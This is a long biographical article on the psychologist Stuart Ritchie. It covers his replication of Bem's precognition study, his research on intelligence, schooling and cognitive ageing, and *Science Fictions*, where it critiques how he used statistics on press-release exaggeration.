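# Stuart Ritchie: from intelligence research to communications at Anthropic

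## The Edinburgh doctorate and the failed replication of Bem's precognition study

Stuart Ritchie is a Scottish psychologist and science writer who has worked in communications at Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, since about January 2024. He received his doctorate from the University of Edinburgh in 2014, supervised by Sergio Della Sala and Robert McIntosh, and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher studying intelligence and cognitive ageing. In the summer of 2018 he became a lecturer at King's College London. His book *Science Fictions*, about fraud, bias, negligence and hype in research, came out in 2020 and was nominated for the Royal Society's science book prize in 2021. He also wrote a newsletter of the same name, first on Substack and from 2023 for the British newspaper *i*. In 2023 he and the science writer Tom Chivers started a podcast, The Studies Show.

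### How false findings get into print

Psychologists usually judge an experiment by its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if no real effect existed. By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as statistically significant. A laboratory that tests twenty effects, none of them real, should therefore expect about one significant result. P-hacking, such as trying several analyses or watching the data come in and stopping when the results look favorable, produces more false positives because it gives a researcher several chances to reach significance. Journals also publish positive or striking results more often than null results (those that show no effect). Because of this publication bias, readers may see the one study that found an effect and none of the nineteen that did not.

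Researchers can check a published study by replicating it, which means running it again as closely as possible to see whether the result recurs. They can also preregister a study by publicly recording its plan before they collect the data, so that they cannot change the plan unnoticed to fit the results. From about 2011 on, psychologists and scientists in other fields discovered that many published findings do not recur when retested. This discovery, known as the replication crisis, began while Ritchie was a doctoral student.

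### A thesis about classrooms

For his thesis, *Studies concerning the application of psychological science to education*, Ritchie reviewed the evidence on five "alternative" techniques that teachers still commonly use, then tested several classroom methods himself. He turned to cognitive ageing later, in his postdoctoral work.

The first was coloured filters, plastic overlays or tinted lenses that some children use to help them read. Ritchie followed up eighteen children who had used them for a year and found no apparent improvement in reading speed or comprehension, though such a small sample could easily miss a modest benefit. Two experiments on short exercise and relaxation breaks, with 212 and 270 children, were inconclusive. Exercise slightly harmed attention and slightly helped memory. Wakeful rest, a quiet pause after learning, had already helped amnesic patients and older people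 to remember, but it did not appear to help young children in a classroom experiment with 284 of them or a controlled experiment with 14.

One technique, retrieval practice, did work. Pupils using it try to recall material from memory, and it was unpopular despite good evidence behind it. Ritchie compared it with mind-mapping, a popular technique with poor evidence, in two samples, of 109 and 209 primary school children. Retrieval practice improved the learning of facts whether or not the children also drew mind maps.

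The last study used a public dataset on more than 18,000 people who had been followed from birth. Reading and mathematics skills in childhood predicted socio-economic status in middle age. The link held after Ritchie adjusted for the family's original status, years of education, motivation and general intelligence, the statistical factor that reflects how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Data of this kind cannot prove that better teaching would raise later status. Ritchie later studied the effects of schooling on intelligence test scores.

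### Bem's ninth experiment

In 2011 Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a prestigious mainstream journal. Eight gave statistically significant evidence for precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. Bem took familiar psychological effects and reversed the order of events. For example, practising a list of words helps people recall it, so Bem tested whether practice would still help if it came after the memory test.

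That was the idea behind Experiment 9, which *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) describes. After three minutes of relaxing music and pictures of outer space, the participant sees 48 common nouns on a computer screen, one at a time for three seconds each, and tries to picture each thing. A surprise test follows, with up to five minutes to type in every word the participant can remember. Only after this test, the computer picks 24 of the 48 words at random. The participant sees these "practice" words again, sorts them into categories and types them out. The other 24, the "control" words, are not shown again.

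Because the practice words were chosen at random after the test, people should on average have remembered as many control words as practice words, but Bem's 50 participants remembered more of the practice words. As Ritchie put it in Live Science's *Controversial Psychic Ability Claim Doesn't Hold up in New Experiments*, "you do the exam and then you study for it afterwards", and the mark goes up. The effect size was d = .42, meaning the average score was 0.42 standard deviations above zero. This was the largest effect in Bem's nine experiments, and more than double the .19 of Experiment 8, which had a similar design.

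Bem did not simply count the difference between the two kinds of word. With P for the practice words a person recalled and C for the control words, the score was

(P − C) × (P + C) ÷ 576 × 100.

Someone who recalled 10 practice words and 8 control words would have a lead of 2 and a total of 18. Their score would be 2 × 18 ÷ 576, or 6.25%. The divisor is 24 × 24, so a person who recalled all the practice words and none of the others would score 100%. Multiplying by the total gives more weight to people who remember more. Someone who recalled 5 practice words and 3 control words would also have a lead of 2, but would score only 2.8%. *Correcting the Past* (Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues, 2012) gives the average for Bem's participants as 4.21%. For somebody who recalls 20 words in all, that is a lead of just over one word.

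### Three attempts to repeat it

Ritchie worked with two psychologists known for their scepticism about the paranormal, Richard Wiseman of the University of Hertfordshire and Chris French of Goldsmiths, University of London. The three chose Experiment 9 because it had the largest effect and because Bem had said it should be among the easiest to repeat. Each ran it at his own university with 50 people, the same number as Bem. They preregistered the studies and used Bem's software and word list, with a few words changed for British participants ("parka" became "anorak").

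A sample of 50 was large enough to detect an effect of .42, the size Bem had reported. Ritchie and colleagues calculated that 41 people would give 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it existed. The three samples together had 99.92% power.

They also fixed a flaw in the original. Because people misspell words when they type quickly, Bem's software flagged any entry it did not recognise for the experimenter to correct or discard. The experimenter could tell at that point whether the word belonged to the practice list, which left room for unconscious bias. Bem acknowledged the flaw but said the corrections made very little difference to the scores. In the replications, two raters who did not know which list a word came from judged each doubtful entry, and a third settled disagreements.

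| Sample | People | Mean score | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bem, Experiment 9 | 50 | 4.21% | .002 |
| Edinburgh | 50 | 0.19% | .46 |
| Goldsmiths | 50 | −2.72% | .94 |
| Hertfordshire | 50 | −0.58% | .61 |
| Three replications combined | 150 | −1.03% | .83 |

The p-values come from one-tailed tests, as Bem's did, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A result in the opposite direction gives a value above .5, as happened in two of the three samples. Deleting all the unrecognised words, or using the simple difference between practice and control words, did not substantially change the results.

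The replications came after heavy press coverage of Bem's paper, so some participants may have known what to expect. They might have tried harder to memorise the words as a result, but they could not have known which 24 the computer would pick.

Ritchie suggested to Live Science that Bem's original result might have been a statistical fluke. In their paper, he and his co-authors favoured flaws in method and statistics as the explanation. Across Bem's nine experiments, the effects were larger where the samples were smaller, which other critics had read as a sign that he stopped collecting data when the results looked favourable. Bem's program also recorded participants' age, test anxiety, experience of meditation and how friendly they seemed, but his article mentioned none of these. It was unclear whether he had checked them for links with precognition. Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues have since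 answered the general charge of selective analysis in *Feeling the future* (2016), where they point out that Bem analysed each experiment in two to four different ways and reached the same conclusions each time.

### The search for a journal

The three sent their paper to the journal that had published Bem's study. Its editor, Eliot Smith, rejected it without sending it to reviewers. He said the journal did not publish replications, "whether successful or unsuccessful", and added, "We don't want to be the Journal of Bem Replication." The Mary Sue's *Controversy as Journal Refuses to Publish Studies That Fail to Support Precognition*, which quotes both remarks, also reports that the journal had rejected a replication that supported Bem. So the policy favored novelty over replication, whatever the result, but it meant that a leading journal had published a striking positive claim and would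 not publish any test of it.

A couple of other journals quickly refused the paper too, but the *British Journal of Psychology* sent it out for review. *Replication, replication, replication* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012), an article in the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes what followed. One reviewer urged publication. The other found no technical fault but objected that sceptical experimenters might have influenced the results, and the editor asked for a fourth study run by a believer in psychic powers. One version of that objection holds that sceptics unconsciously use their own psychic powers to suppress those of the participants. Ritchie and his colleagues replied that the objection assumed what they were trying to test, and they withdrew the paper. Ritchie had called the request "a bit silly" in a 2011 account to a journalist, quoted in *Annals of Interesting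 Peer Review Decisions* (Farrell, 2011). The details of this review come only from Ritchie and his co-authors.

PLoS ONE, an open-access journal, received the paper on 16 December 2011 and published it on 14 March 2012.

In the magazine article, Ritchie and colleagues wrote that they had tested only one of the nine experiments and had not ruled out precognition. They argued that exact replications are the cleanest test of a surprising claim, because any change of procedure gives its defenders a way to explain a failure. Journals should therefore think twice before rejecting, without review, a replication of work they have published, especially now that online publication makes space less scarce. Their preferred solution was a prospective meta-analysis, in which several laboratories would agree on the design, sample sizes and analyses in advance and pool their results at the end. They also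 wondered how many researchers had failed to replicate less outlandish findings and had never managed to publish, or never tried.

The journals refused a dull negative study, although one of them had accepted a positive study with the same set-up. This "got me into the whole 'science has serious problems' thing", Ritchie later wrote in a newsletter, *Psychic pornography experiments can teach scientists a thing or two*. He also discusses the episode in *Science Fictions*.

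### Bem's objections

Bem replied in the same magazine and in a comment on the PLoS ONE paper, making three main points, some better than others.

Bem's first complaint was that the paper left out evidence supporting his findings. Wiseman had set up an online registry for replications of Bem's work, with a deadline of 1 December 2011. In his comment, which The Daily Grail quotes at length, Bem counted six studies of the recall effect completed by that date. Three were the failures from Edinburgh, Goldsmiths and Hertfordshire, and two had succeeded, one of them in Italy with Italian words. The criticism is fair, because Ritchie and colleagues cited another failed replication in support of their conclusion but did not mention the successes.

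Bem also argued that people expect too much of a single replication, since real effects often fail to reach significance the second time, and that it was too early for firm conclusions. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the effect. If it was .42, as Bem had reported, three failures in a row would be very surprising, so the replications were strong evidence against an effect that large. If it was nearer .08, even the combined sample of 150 had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it, so the replications were weak evidence against a very small effect.

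Bem's last objection was again the experimenter effect, because the three replicators were well-known sceptics, while he and those who had run the successful studies were at least neutral. He pointed to earlier experiments in which Wiseman and a believer, Marilyn Schlitz, had followed identical procedures and only Schlitz had obtained positive results. Ritchie and colleagues replied that the largest and most tightly controlled study in that series, published in 2006, had found no effect for either experimenter. Bem had also designed his own experiment so that a computer ran nearly all of it, to keep such influences out. At two of the three British sites, assistants or a student had dealt with the participants, rather than the sceptics themselves.

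### Larger tests

In August 2012 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* did publish another team's failed replication of Bem. Galak and colleagues had run seven experiments on the recall effect with 3,289 people, and the average score was −0.04%. One of the seven barely reached significance. They then pooled every known replication of Experiments 8 and 9, including the positive ones that Bem had complained about. The average effect was 0.04, not significantly different from zero, and it fell to 0.02 without Bem's own two experiments. Their data also bear on the experimenter effect. Researchers who expected to find precognition seemed at first to get better results, but their average was also 0.02 once Bem's own studies were left out.

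Most of these 3,289 people took part online, and Bem later objected that nobody had supervised them. Galak and colleagues had anticipated this concern and given 69 online participants the practice before the test, in the ordinary order. Of these, 68 remembered more of the practised words, so online participants were evidently paying enough attention for ordinary practice to work.

Bem's fullest defence is the 2016 meta-analysis, which covers 90 experiments from 33 laboratories with 12,406 participants. Bem and colleagues found a small overall effect of 0.09, far beyond what chance alone would produce, and 0.06 in independent replications. Of the tasks taken from Bem's paper, recall had the weakest result. Its 27 experiments averaged 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero, although the 15 exact replications averaged 0.08. They suggested that precognition works in fast, automatic tasks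 and that slow, deliberate ones such as recall interfere with it, but they drew that distinction only after seeing the results. Most of their checks for missing or selectively reported studies still left a positive effect, but one reduced it to 0.01.

Pooling studies cannot remove biases that most of them share, so a better test was a new experiment whose design both sides accepted beforehand. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues ran one, the Transparent Psi Project, and reported it in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (2023). They settled the design with a panel, including Bem, of 15 proponents and 14 opponents of the psychic interpretation. They repeated Bem's Experiment 1 rather than the recall task that Ritchie had tested. In Experiment 1, people guess which of two curtains on a screen hides a picture before the computer has chosen the side. Bem had reported 53.07%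 correct guesses when the pictures were erotic, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The new team posted its data online as they came in and had outside auditors. Across ten laboratories, 2,115 people guessed right 49.89% of the time.

French asked in *The Transparent Psi Project* where the headlines were. Ritchie wrote admiringly about the study in his newsletter and asked scientists who do not preregister their work or share their data, "if the parapsychologists can do it, why can't you?"

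In November 2025, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues published a still larger report, *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*. They tested 26,483 people on an online version of the same curtain task in three successive studies. The first found no precognition, but participants guessed correctly 49.48% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The team preregistered a second study to test whether this dip was real, and it appeared again, at 49.65% (p = .013), in the opposite direction to Bem's effect. The third and largest study found 50.07%, which is consistent with chance. Walleczek and colleagues think a false positive is the more plausible explanation for the second result, though they say its source remains unidentified.

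## Research on intelligence and cognitive ageing, and the first book

After his thesis on classroom methods, Ritchie joined the group of Ian Deary, an Edinburgh psychologist who studies how mental ability changes over a lifetime. Much of the group's work concerns general intelligence, or g, which is what mental tests as different as defining words and arranging blocks have in common. The English psychologist Charles Spearman named it in 1904. Psychologists calculate g with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the smallest number of underlying scores that can account for the overlap between tests. An IQ score, which sums up performance on a set of such tests, is a rough measure of g. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Psychologists still disagree about what produces the pattern in test results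 that g describes.

Researchers prefer to study ageing by following the same people for years, in a cohort study. If they compared 70-year-olds with 30-year-olds, they could mistake a difference between generations, such as shorter schooling, for an effect of age. Deary's group had an unusually long record to work with because Scotland had given an intelligence test to 70,805 children aged about 11 in 1947. Between 2004 and 2007 the group examined 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area, aged about 70, most of whom had taken that test as children. These people, born in 1936, are known as the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936.

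### Visual speed and mental decline

According to one theory of ageing, reasoning gets worse because simple mental operations slow down. This is hard to test because most measures of mental speed require people to write or press buttons, and hands also slow down with age. Ritchie, Tucker-Drob and Deary (2014), in *A strong link between speed of visual discrimination and cognitive ageing*, used a task that avoids this problem. Two vertical lines of clearly different lengths flash up on a screen, and a pattern then covers them. The participant says which line was longer, taking as long as they like. Only the time the lines are visible varies, and in this cohort it ranged from 6 to 200 milliseconds over 150 trials, according to *Brain Peak Width of Skeletonized Mean Diffusivity (PSMD) and Cognitive Function*. People who need less time to see the difference have a better "inspection time".

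Cohort members did this task and four tests of reasoning and memory at about ages 70, 73 and 76, and 628 had full data. Performance on the inspection time task and intelligence both fell by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. People with better inspection times also tended to have higher intelligence (a correlation of .46, where 1 would be a perfect match). People whose inspection time worsened most also tended to decline most in intelligence, with a stronger correlation of .78.

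That second figure is much less certain than it looks. Its p-value was .035, so the true link could be a good deal weaker. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledged that the study could not show whether slower perception causes poorer reasoning or the reverse. They found very similar correlations when they used ordinary speed tests instead, which suggests that slow hand movements had not created the link in earlier research.

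### Does schooling raise intelligence?

People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, but this could be because brighter children stay in school longer. Making some children leave school early to test this would be unethical, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined three kinds of study that each deal with the problem in a different way. Elliot Tucker-Drob, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, had also worked on the inspection time study. The two counted a score on any objective cognitive test as intelligence, and considered only differences in education after age six.

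The first kind of study tests people before their education diverges and again afterwards. Researchers can then compare adults who had the same childhood score but different amounts of education. If only early ability mattered, the extra years should make no difference to the later score. One such study, of three American and British cohorts, found that people who had completed university scored higher in midlife than their adolescent scores would predict. But people choose how long to study, and those who study longer may differ in ways that the early test did not measure.

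Changes in the law remove much of that choice. In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling by two years, but municipalities made the change at different times, so pupils of the same age got more or less schooling depending on where they lived. To estimate the effect of a year, researchers divide the rise in test scores by the rise in schooling. If a reform kept pupils in school half a year longer on average and raised scores by one point, the estimate would be two points a year. This assumes that the reform affected scores only by keeping pupils in school. The Norwegian estimate was about 3.7 IQ points a year, measured when young men took the army's entrance test. Such estimates mainly concern pupils who would otherwise have left as soon as they could, and may not hold for a year of university.

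The third kind of study uses the cut-off date for starting school. A child born just before the cut-off starts a year earlier than one born just after it, although they are almost the same age. Researchers plot test scores against age within each school year, extend the lines to the cut-off and measure the jump between them. An Israeli study of more than 12,000 children, aged about 10 to 12, found that a year of schooling raised scores about twice as much as a year of age. The method fails if the age trend changes near the cut-off, or if many children start school early or late. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob excluded five studies that did not explicitly report how they had handled these problems.

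In all they had 142 estimates from 42 data sets, covering 615,812 people.

| Kind of study | Data sets | People | Average age at final test | IQ points per extra year | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling for earlier scores | 10 | 51,645 | 63 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| Changes in compulsory schooling | 12 | 456,963 | 48 | 2.06 | 1.37 |
| School-entry cut-offs | 20 | 107,204 | 10 | 5.23 | 4.24 |

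The average across all three was 3.4 points, but it combines quite different measurements. The cut-off studies tested children still at school, often on subjects they had just been taught. The estimated gain in these studies was 6.2 points on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cut-off study that had checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood, and advised caution about the size of this effect.

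The other two designs are better evidence of whether the benefit lasts. In the studies that controlled for earlier scores, the benefit fell from about 2.2 points per year of education at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83. The studies of law changes showed no such decline, even in people aged about 70. This is surprising because the benefits of preschool programmes designed to raise intelligence tend to fade by early adulthood. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggested that longer education may lead people into more demanding jobs, which then help maintain the gain, but they had no data to test this.

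They ran four checks for publication bias and concluded that there was little. Among the law-change studies, the unpublished ones reported larger effects than the published ones, the opposite of what publication bias would produce. Even so, the correction in the table lowers the estimate from the law-change studies by a third. They put their data and analysis code online but did not preregister the study, although Ritchie had preregistered the precognition replications and later urged other scientists to preregister their work.

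A genetic study, *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*, later reached a similar figure using a different method, Mendelian randomisation, which treats the chance inheritance of genetic variants as a natural experiment. It found that an additional year of education raised intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points. It also found that intelligence had an effect of similar size on education, so the usual explanation, that brighter children stay in education longer, is also true.

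The smallest of the three estimates is also the least secure. A childhood test measures ability with some error. Of two children with the same score, the one who later goes to university probably had slightly higher ability than the score indicated, and would have done better as an adult even without university. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had noted that their control for early ability was therefore only partial. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, a 2024 paper on whether higher education affects intelligence at all, included this error in the calculation and found a smaller apparent benefit. The criticism does not apply to the evidence from school-entry dates and law changes, which concerns basic schooling.

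Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether four extra years of schooling bring four times the gain of one. One study suggested that children who start at a disadvantage gain most. People with higher IQs tend to be healthier and do better at work, but nobody had shown that IQ points gained through schooling bring the same advantages.

### General intelligence or specific skills

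A person's IQ score can rise without a rise in general intelligence, or g. A pupil who learns a lot of words will do better on the vocabulary part of a test, and so get a higher total, without getting better at puzzles. The 2018 analysis could not show whether education raises g or only specific skills, because nearly all the studies reported scores on separate tests rather than g. But Ritchie had already studied the question with two Edinburgh colleagues.

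*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) used the Lothian cohort's test from age 11 and ten tests from age 70. If schooling raises general cognitive ability (g), all ten scores should rise, and those most closely tied to g should rise most. If it improves specific skills, some scores should rise and others need not. Ritchie and his colleagues compared three statistical models. In the first, education affected the tests only through g. In the second, it also affected a couple of tests directly. In the third, it affected individual tests but not g.

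The model without g fitted best. In that model, education was directly linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to a test of memory for stories. It had no direct link to the other three, in which people must hold numbers, letters or positions in mind. An earlier study of the same cohort had found that people with more schooling were no quicker on simple tasks, including inspection time. As early as 1927, Spearman had written that education normally has little if any influence on g.

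However, all three models fitted the data well and differed very little on the usual overall measures. A direct statistical comparison clearly favoured the last model, and this result held after several changes to the analysis. Most cohort members had also left school at a similar age, with an average of 10.7 years of education and a standard deviation of only 1.1. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, schooling might have raised g in youth, and the effect might have faded by age 70. They had only one childhood test to control for, and their participants had scored above the Scottish average as children. They also argued that better memory or reasoning would be well worth having even if g stayed the same.

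### King's College London

Ritchie moved to King's in 2018 and worked in its Social, Genetic and Developmental Psychiatry Centre. Sources differ on his rank. The Royal Society called him a lecturer in 2021, as did the podcast Clearer Thinking in January 2023, while Education Next, an American education journal, calls him a senior lecturer without giving a date. He may have been promoted in his last year there. He was at Anthropic by January 2024, so he probably left King's during the preceding year.

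While at King's he held a research fellowship from the Jacobs Foundation, a Swiss organisation that funds work on children and learning. He planned to study how education affects mental abilities, how children overcome early adversity, and how far genes can predict a child's development. He intended to check each result in several cohorts, including some from countries that psychologists usually neglect, instead of waiting for others to replicate it. He also promised to preregister studies and share his code.

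### *Intelligence: All That Matters*

Ritchie was still a postdoctoral researcher when he made the public case for intelligence research in his first book, *Intelligence: All That Matters*. Times Bookshop lists the 160-page introduction as published on 18 June 2015, although some sources give 2016. According to its publisher, Hachette Australia, Ritchie argues that IQ scores are related to educational success, income and even life expectancy, are genetically influenced, and are linked to measures of the brain. Ritchie wrote for Big Think that he almost always hears the complaint that IQ tests only measure how good people are at IQ tests. The book's argument also answers that complaint, because tests that measured nothing else should not predict how long people live.

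The book takes a middle position on genes and environment. Bristow reports in *Intelligence*, a review for the education newspaper Schools Week, that Ritchie puts the inherited share at 50 per cent for the population as a whole and also argues that education and social class affect IQ. The 50 per cent refers to differences between people, not to the share of any one person's intelligence that comes from their genes. The classic evidence comes from comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with non-identical twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If the IQs of identical twins correlated at .75 and those of non-identical twins at .50, researchers would double the gap of .25 and estimate heritability at 50 per cent.

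The psychologist Oliver James disputed this method in a letter to the British Psychological Society's magazine. He argued that parents treat identical twins more alike, and that the DNA variants found so far explained only 1 to 5 per cent of the differences in psychological traits. Ritchie (2015) replied in *Jump the gun and you will be shot down* that researchers can know a trait is heritable before they know which genes are involved, because each gene has a tiny effect and finding them takes huge samples. He added that genetic influence also shows up in adoption studies and in a newer method that compares the DNA of unrelated people, neither of which depends on how parents treat twins. The reply is strong but much ruder than it needed to be. Ritchie compared James to King Canute and predicted that he would "look even sillier in a few years".

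Specialists liked the book. Douglas Detterman, who founded the journal *Intelligence*, wrote that he hoped it would sell a million copies, which Thompson (2015) reported with delight in *Doug Detterman on Stuart Ritchie*. Bristow also recommended it, but thought it "somewhat partial". He felt that Ritchie said too little about the limits of intelligence tests and dismissed Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences too quickly.

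Bristow's other objection is to the misuse of tests, a history that helps to explain why the subject is so touchy in Britain. For decades, test results at about age 11 decided which children went to academic grammar schools and which to the less prestigious secondary moderns. Bristow thinks this misuse was the problem, while Ritchie blames the poor quality of the secondary moderns rather than the tests. In a 2016 talk to Edinburgh Skeptics, Ritchie said that IQ has a "toxic reputation" and that anyone who mentions it in polite company risks being called an elitist, "or perhaps worse". He was still answering the same objections in February 2025, in The Studies Show's *Episode 64 IQ*.

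### Ken Richardson's case against the tests

Ken Richardson, a psychologist formerly at the Open University, has criticised IQ testing for decades. In a letter to Times Higher Education, he described IQ as a social ladder turned into numbers, which helps to keep people "in their places". His more technical argument is about what the tests measure. Doctors trust the height of a column of mercury as a measure of blood pressure because they understand how the pressure raises the column. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (Richardson and Norgate, 2015) argues that nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and quotes Deary himself as saying so.

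Without such a theory, psychologists defend the tests by pointing to what they predict. IQ correlates at about .5 with school achievement, but Richardson and Norgate reply that the designers chose questions resembling schoolwork, so the two are partly the same test. Income and occupation have a similar problem, because employers select people by their school results. Job performance looks like a fairer test, and its correlation with IQ is also usually given as .5.

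However, hundreds of studies before the 1970s had found correlations of only .2 to .3. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that these figures were too low for two main reasons. First, supervisors' ratings of workers are unreliable, which lowers the measured correlation. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so a raw .25 with a reliability of .5 becomes .35. Second, employers tend not to hire people with low scores, and the correlation is weaker within the narrower range of people they do hire. Adjusting for this raises the figure further, and the two corrections together roughly double it.

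Richardson and Norgate accept that this was a major advance in method, but doubt that the original data are good enough to support it. Many studies did not report how reliable their ratings were. Supervisors' judgements also vary with a worker's height and looks, and correcting for random error does not remove this bias. In one study of salespeople, mental ability correlated at .40 with supervisors' ratings but only .04 with actual sales.

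Defenders of the tests point to the amount of evidence. *Stronger Together*, a 2018 paper, cites reviews covering more than 20,000 studies and five million people, with an average correlation of .50. But if the studies all depend on similar corrections, their number cannot show that those corrections are right. The safest conclusion is that IQ predicts job performance, but that the size of the link is uncertain. The size matters to an employer because a correlation of .25 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in workers' performance, while one of .50 accounts for 25 per cent.

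The lack of a full theory matters, but a test can make useful predictions before anyone understands why it works. Inspection time also correlates with intelligence, and it is hard to explain as disguised schoolwork because it only requires people to see which of two lines is longer. Richardson and Norgate object that correlations with such simple tasks are small and may reflect anxiety or motivation. Ritchie's own research supports them on one point, because if a year of school raises IQ scores by improving specific skills, the scores partly measure how much schooling a person has had.

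## "Science Fictions" and the journalism around it

In July 2020 Ritchie published his second book, *Science Fictions*, which applies the complaint he first made after the Bem replications to all of science. Science is supposed to correct itself as researchers publish what they did, others check it, and false claims drop out. In the 1940s the sociologist Robert Merton described the norms that make this possible: scientists should judge a claim without regard to who made it, share their findings, put the truth before personal gain, and test everything, including ideas they like. Ritchie argues that scientists too often fall short of these norms through fraud, bias, negligence and hype, and that the rewards for publishing encourage all four.

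Correction can be slow even when it comes. In one famous experiment on "priming", the idea that subtle cues change behaviour, people who had seen words such as "grey" and "Florida" seemed to walk more slowly afterwards. Econlib's *Brains and Bias*, the first half of a two-part review, recounts that later attempts to repeat the experiment found no such effect. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had relied on priming research in a bestselling book, took about six years to admit that he had trusted it too much.

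### Fraud, bias and negligence

One of Ritchie's examples of fraud is Paolo Macchiarini, a surgeon who reported in *The Lancet* in 2008 that he had successfully transplanted a windpipe. Patients died painfully in several countries before he was exposed for faking data, according to the National Association of Scholars' *Can Science be Saved?*. Ritchie also criticises the journal and Sweden's Karolinska Institute, where Macchiarini worked. Both faced up to the misconduct only after journalists forced them to.

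Ritchie uses "bias" for the mostly unconscious preferences that push results in one direction, and he includes publication bias and p-hacking. The chapter opens with Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century American who measured skulls from different human races and reported that white people's were the largest on average. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould reanalysed the figures and concluded that Morton's errors all favoured that result. But anthropologists later remeasured the skulls and found that Morton's errors had gone both ways, while Gould's own had all gone in one direction.

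Negligence is carelessness, such as mistakes in entering or analysing data. Ritchie's examples include a 2010 paper in which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth is much lower in countries with very high government debt. Politicians used the finding to argue for spending cuts. In 2013, after obtaining the spreadsheet behind the paper, other economists discovered that a formula had left five of the twenty countries out of an average.

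### Hype

Ritchie uses "hype" for claims about research that go beyond the evidence, whoever makes them. His main example began in 2010, when NASA announced a press conference about a finding that would "impact the search for evidence of extraterrestrial life". People online speculated that NASA had discovered aliens. The researchers actually claimed in *Science* that bacteria from Mono Lake in California could grow using arsenic in place of phosphorus, which all known life needs.

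In a review of *Science Fictions* for Times Higher Education, the biologist David Sanders (2020) objects that hype was only part of the problem with the "arsenic life" paper in *Science*. He was among the first to notice that the researchers' data showed phosphate in their arsenic supply, so the bacteria may never have had to do without phosphorus. He was shocked that the journal had still not retracted the paper after ten years. *Science* retracted it in July 2025, although the researchers disagreed. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025) reports that the retraction had been in preparation since at least October 2024, after a New York Times reporter contacted the journal.

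Most press releases are much less dramatic. Ritchie complains that they make decent research look more important than it is, and he argues that scientists can't blame the press office, because they are heavily involved in writing the releases and sometimes draft the whole text. Thingfinder's 2021 blog post *If press release exaggerated claim* reproduces the page on which he sets out the evidence.

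That evidence comes mainly from *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), a study by a team at Cardiff University published in the medical journal *BMJ*. The team collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article behind it and with any news stories that followed, 668 in all. They counted a release or news story as exaggerated if it went further than the article.

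They looked for three kinds of exaggeration. They rated advice on four levels, from none to explicit advice to the reader. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranked low and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" ranked highest. The analysis of causal claims included only observational studies, which can show that two things go together but cannot by themselves show that one causes the other. For research on animals, cells or computer simulations, they recorded whether the text presented the results as being about people.

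| Kind of exaggeration | Releases exaggerated | News exaggerated when the release was | News exaggerated when the release was not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 85 of 213 (40%) | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause from correlation | 60 of 182 (33%) | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Non-human research applied to humans | 38 of 105 (36%) | 86% | 10% | 56 |

Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that the study was itself observational, so something in a journal article might have led press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. The study also used the journal articles as its baseline, so a release that repeated an article's overblown claims counted as accurate. The true rate of exaggeration may therefore be higher.

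Exaggeration also didn't clearly help press releases get into the news. Releases with each of the three kinds of exaggeration were covered about seven percentage points more often than those without it, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

### How Ritchie uses the evidence

Ritchie reports the main percentages correctly, but omits an important detail about one of them. He writes that 40 per cent of the releases the team examined gave unwarranted advice, but that figure covers only the 213 sets in which the release, the article or the news gave any advice. As a share of all 462 releases, it is 18 per cent.

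A more serious mistake is that Ritchie treats odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. He writes that when the press release exaggerated first, exaggerated news was 6.5 times more likely for advice, 20 times for causal claims and "a whopping 56 times more likely" for animal research. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For causal claims, the chance of exaggerated news was 81 per cent when the press release exaggerated and 18 per cent when it did not. The odds were therefore about 4.3 and 0.22, a ratio of about 20, but 81 per cent is only 4.5 times 18 per cent. Calculated the same way, exaggerated news was about 3.4 times as likely for advice and nine times as likely for animal research. These are still large differences. The 56 is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 15 to 211.

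Ritchie then misdescribes a randomised trial. He writes that the Cardiff team added unwarranted causal statements to randomly chosen press releases, and concludes that "exaggeration caused exaggeration". Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) did the opposite in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine press offices sent them 312 releases. For a random selection, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a caveat about cause and effect, or both. The control releases got a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could reject any suggestion.

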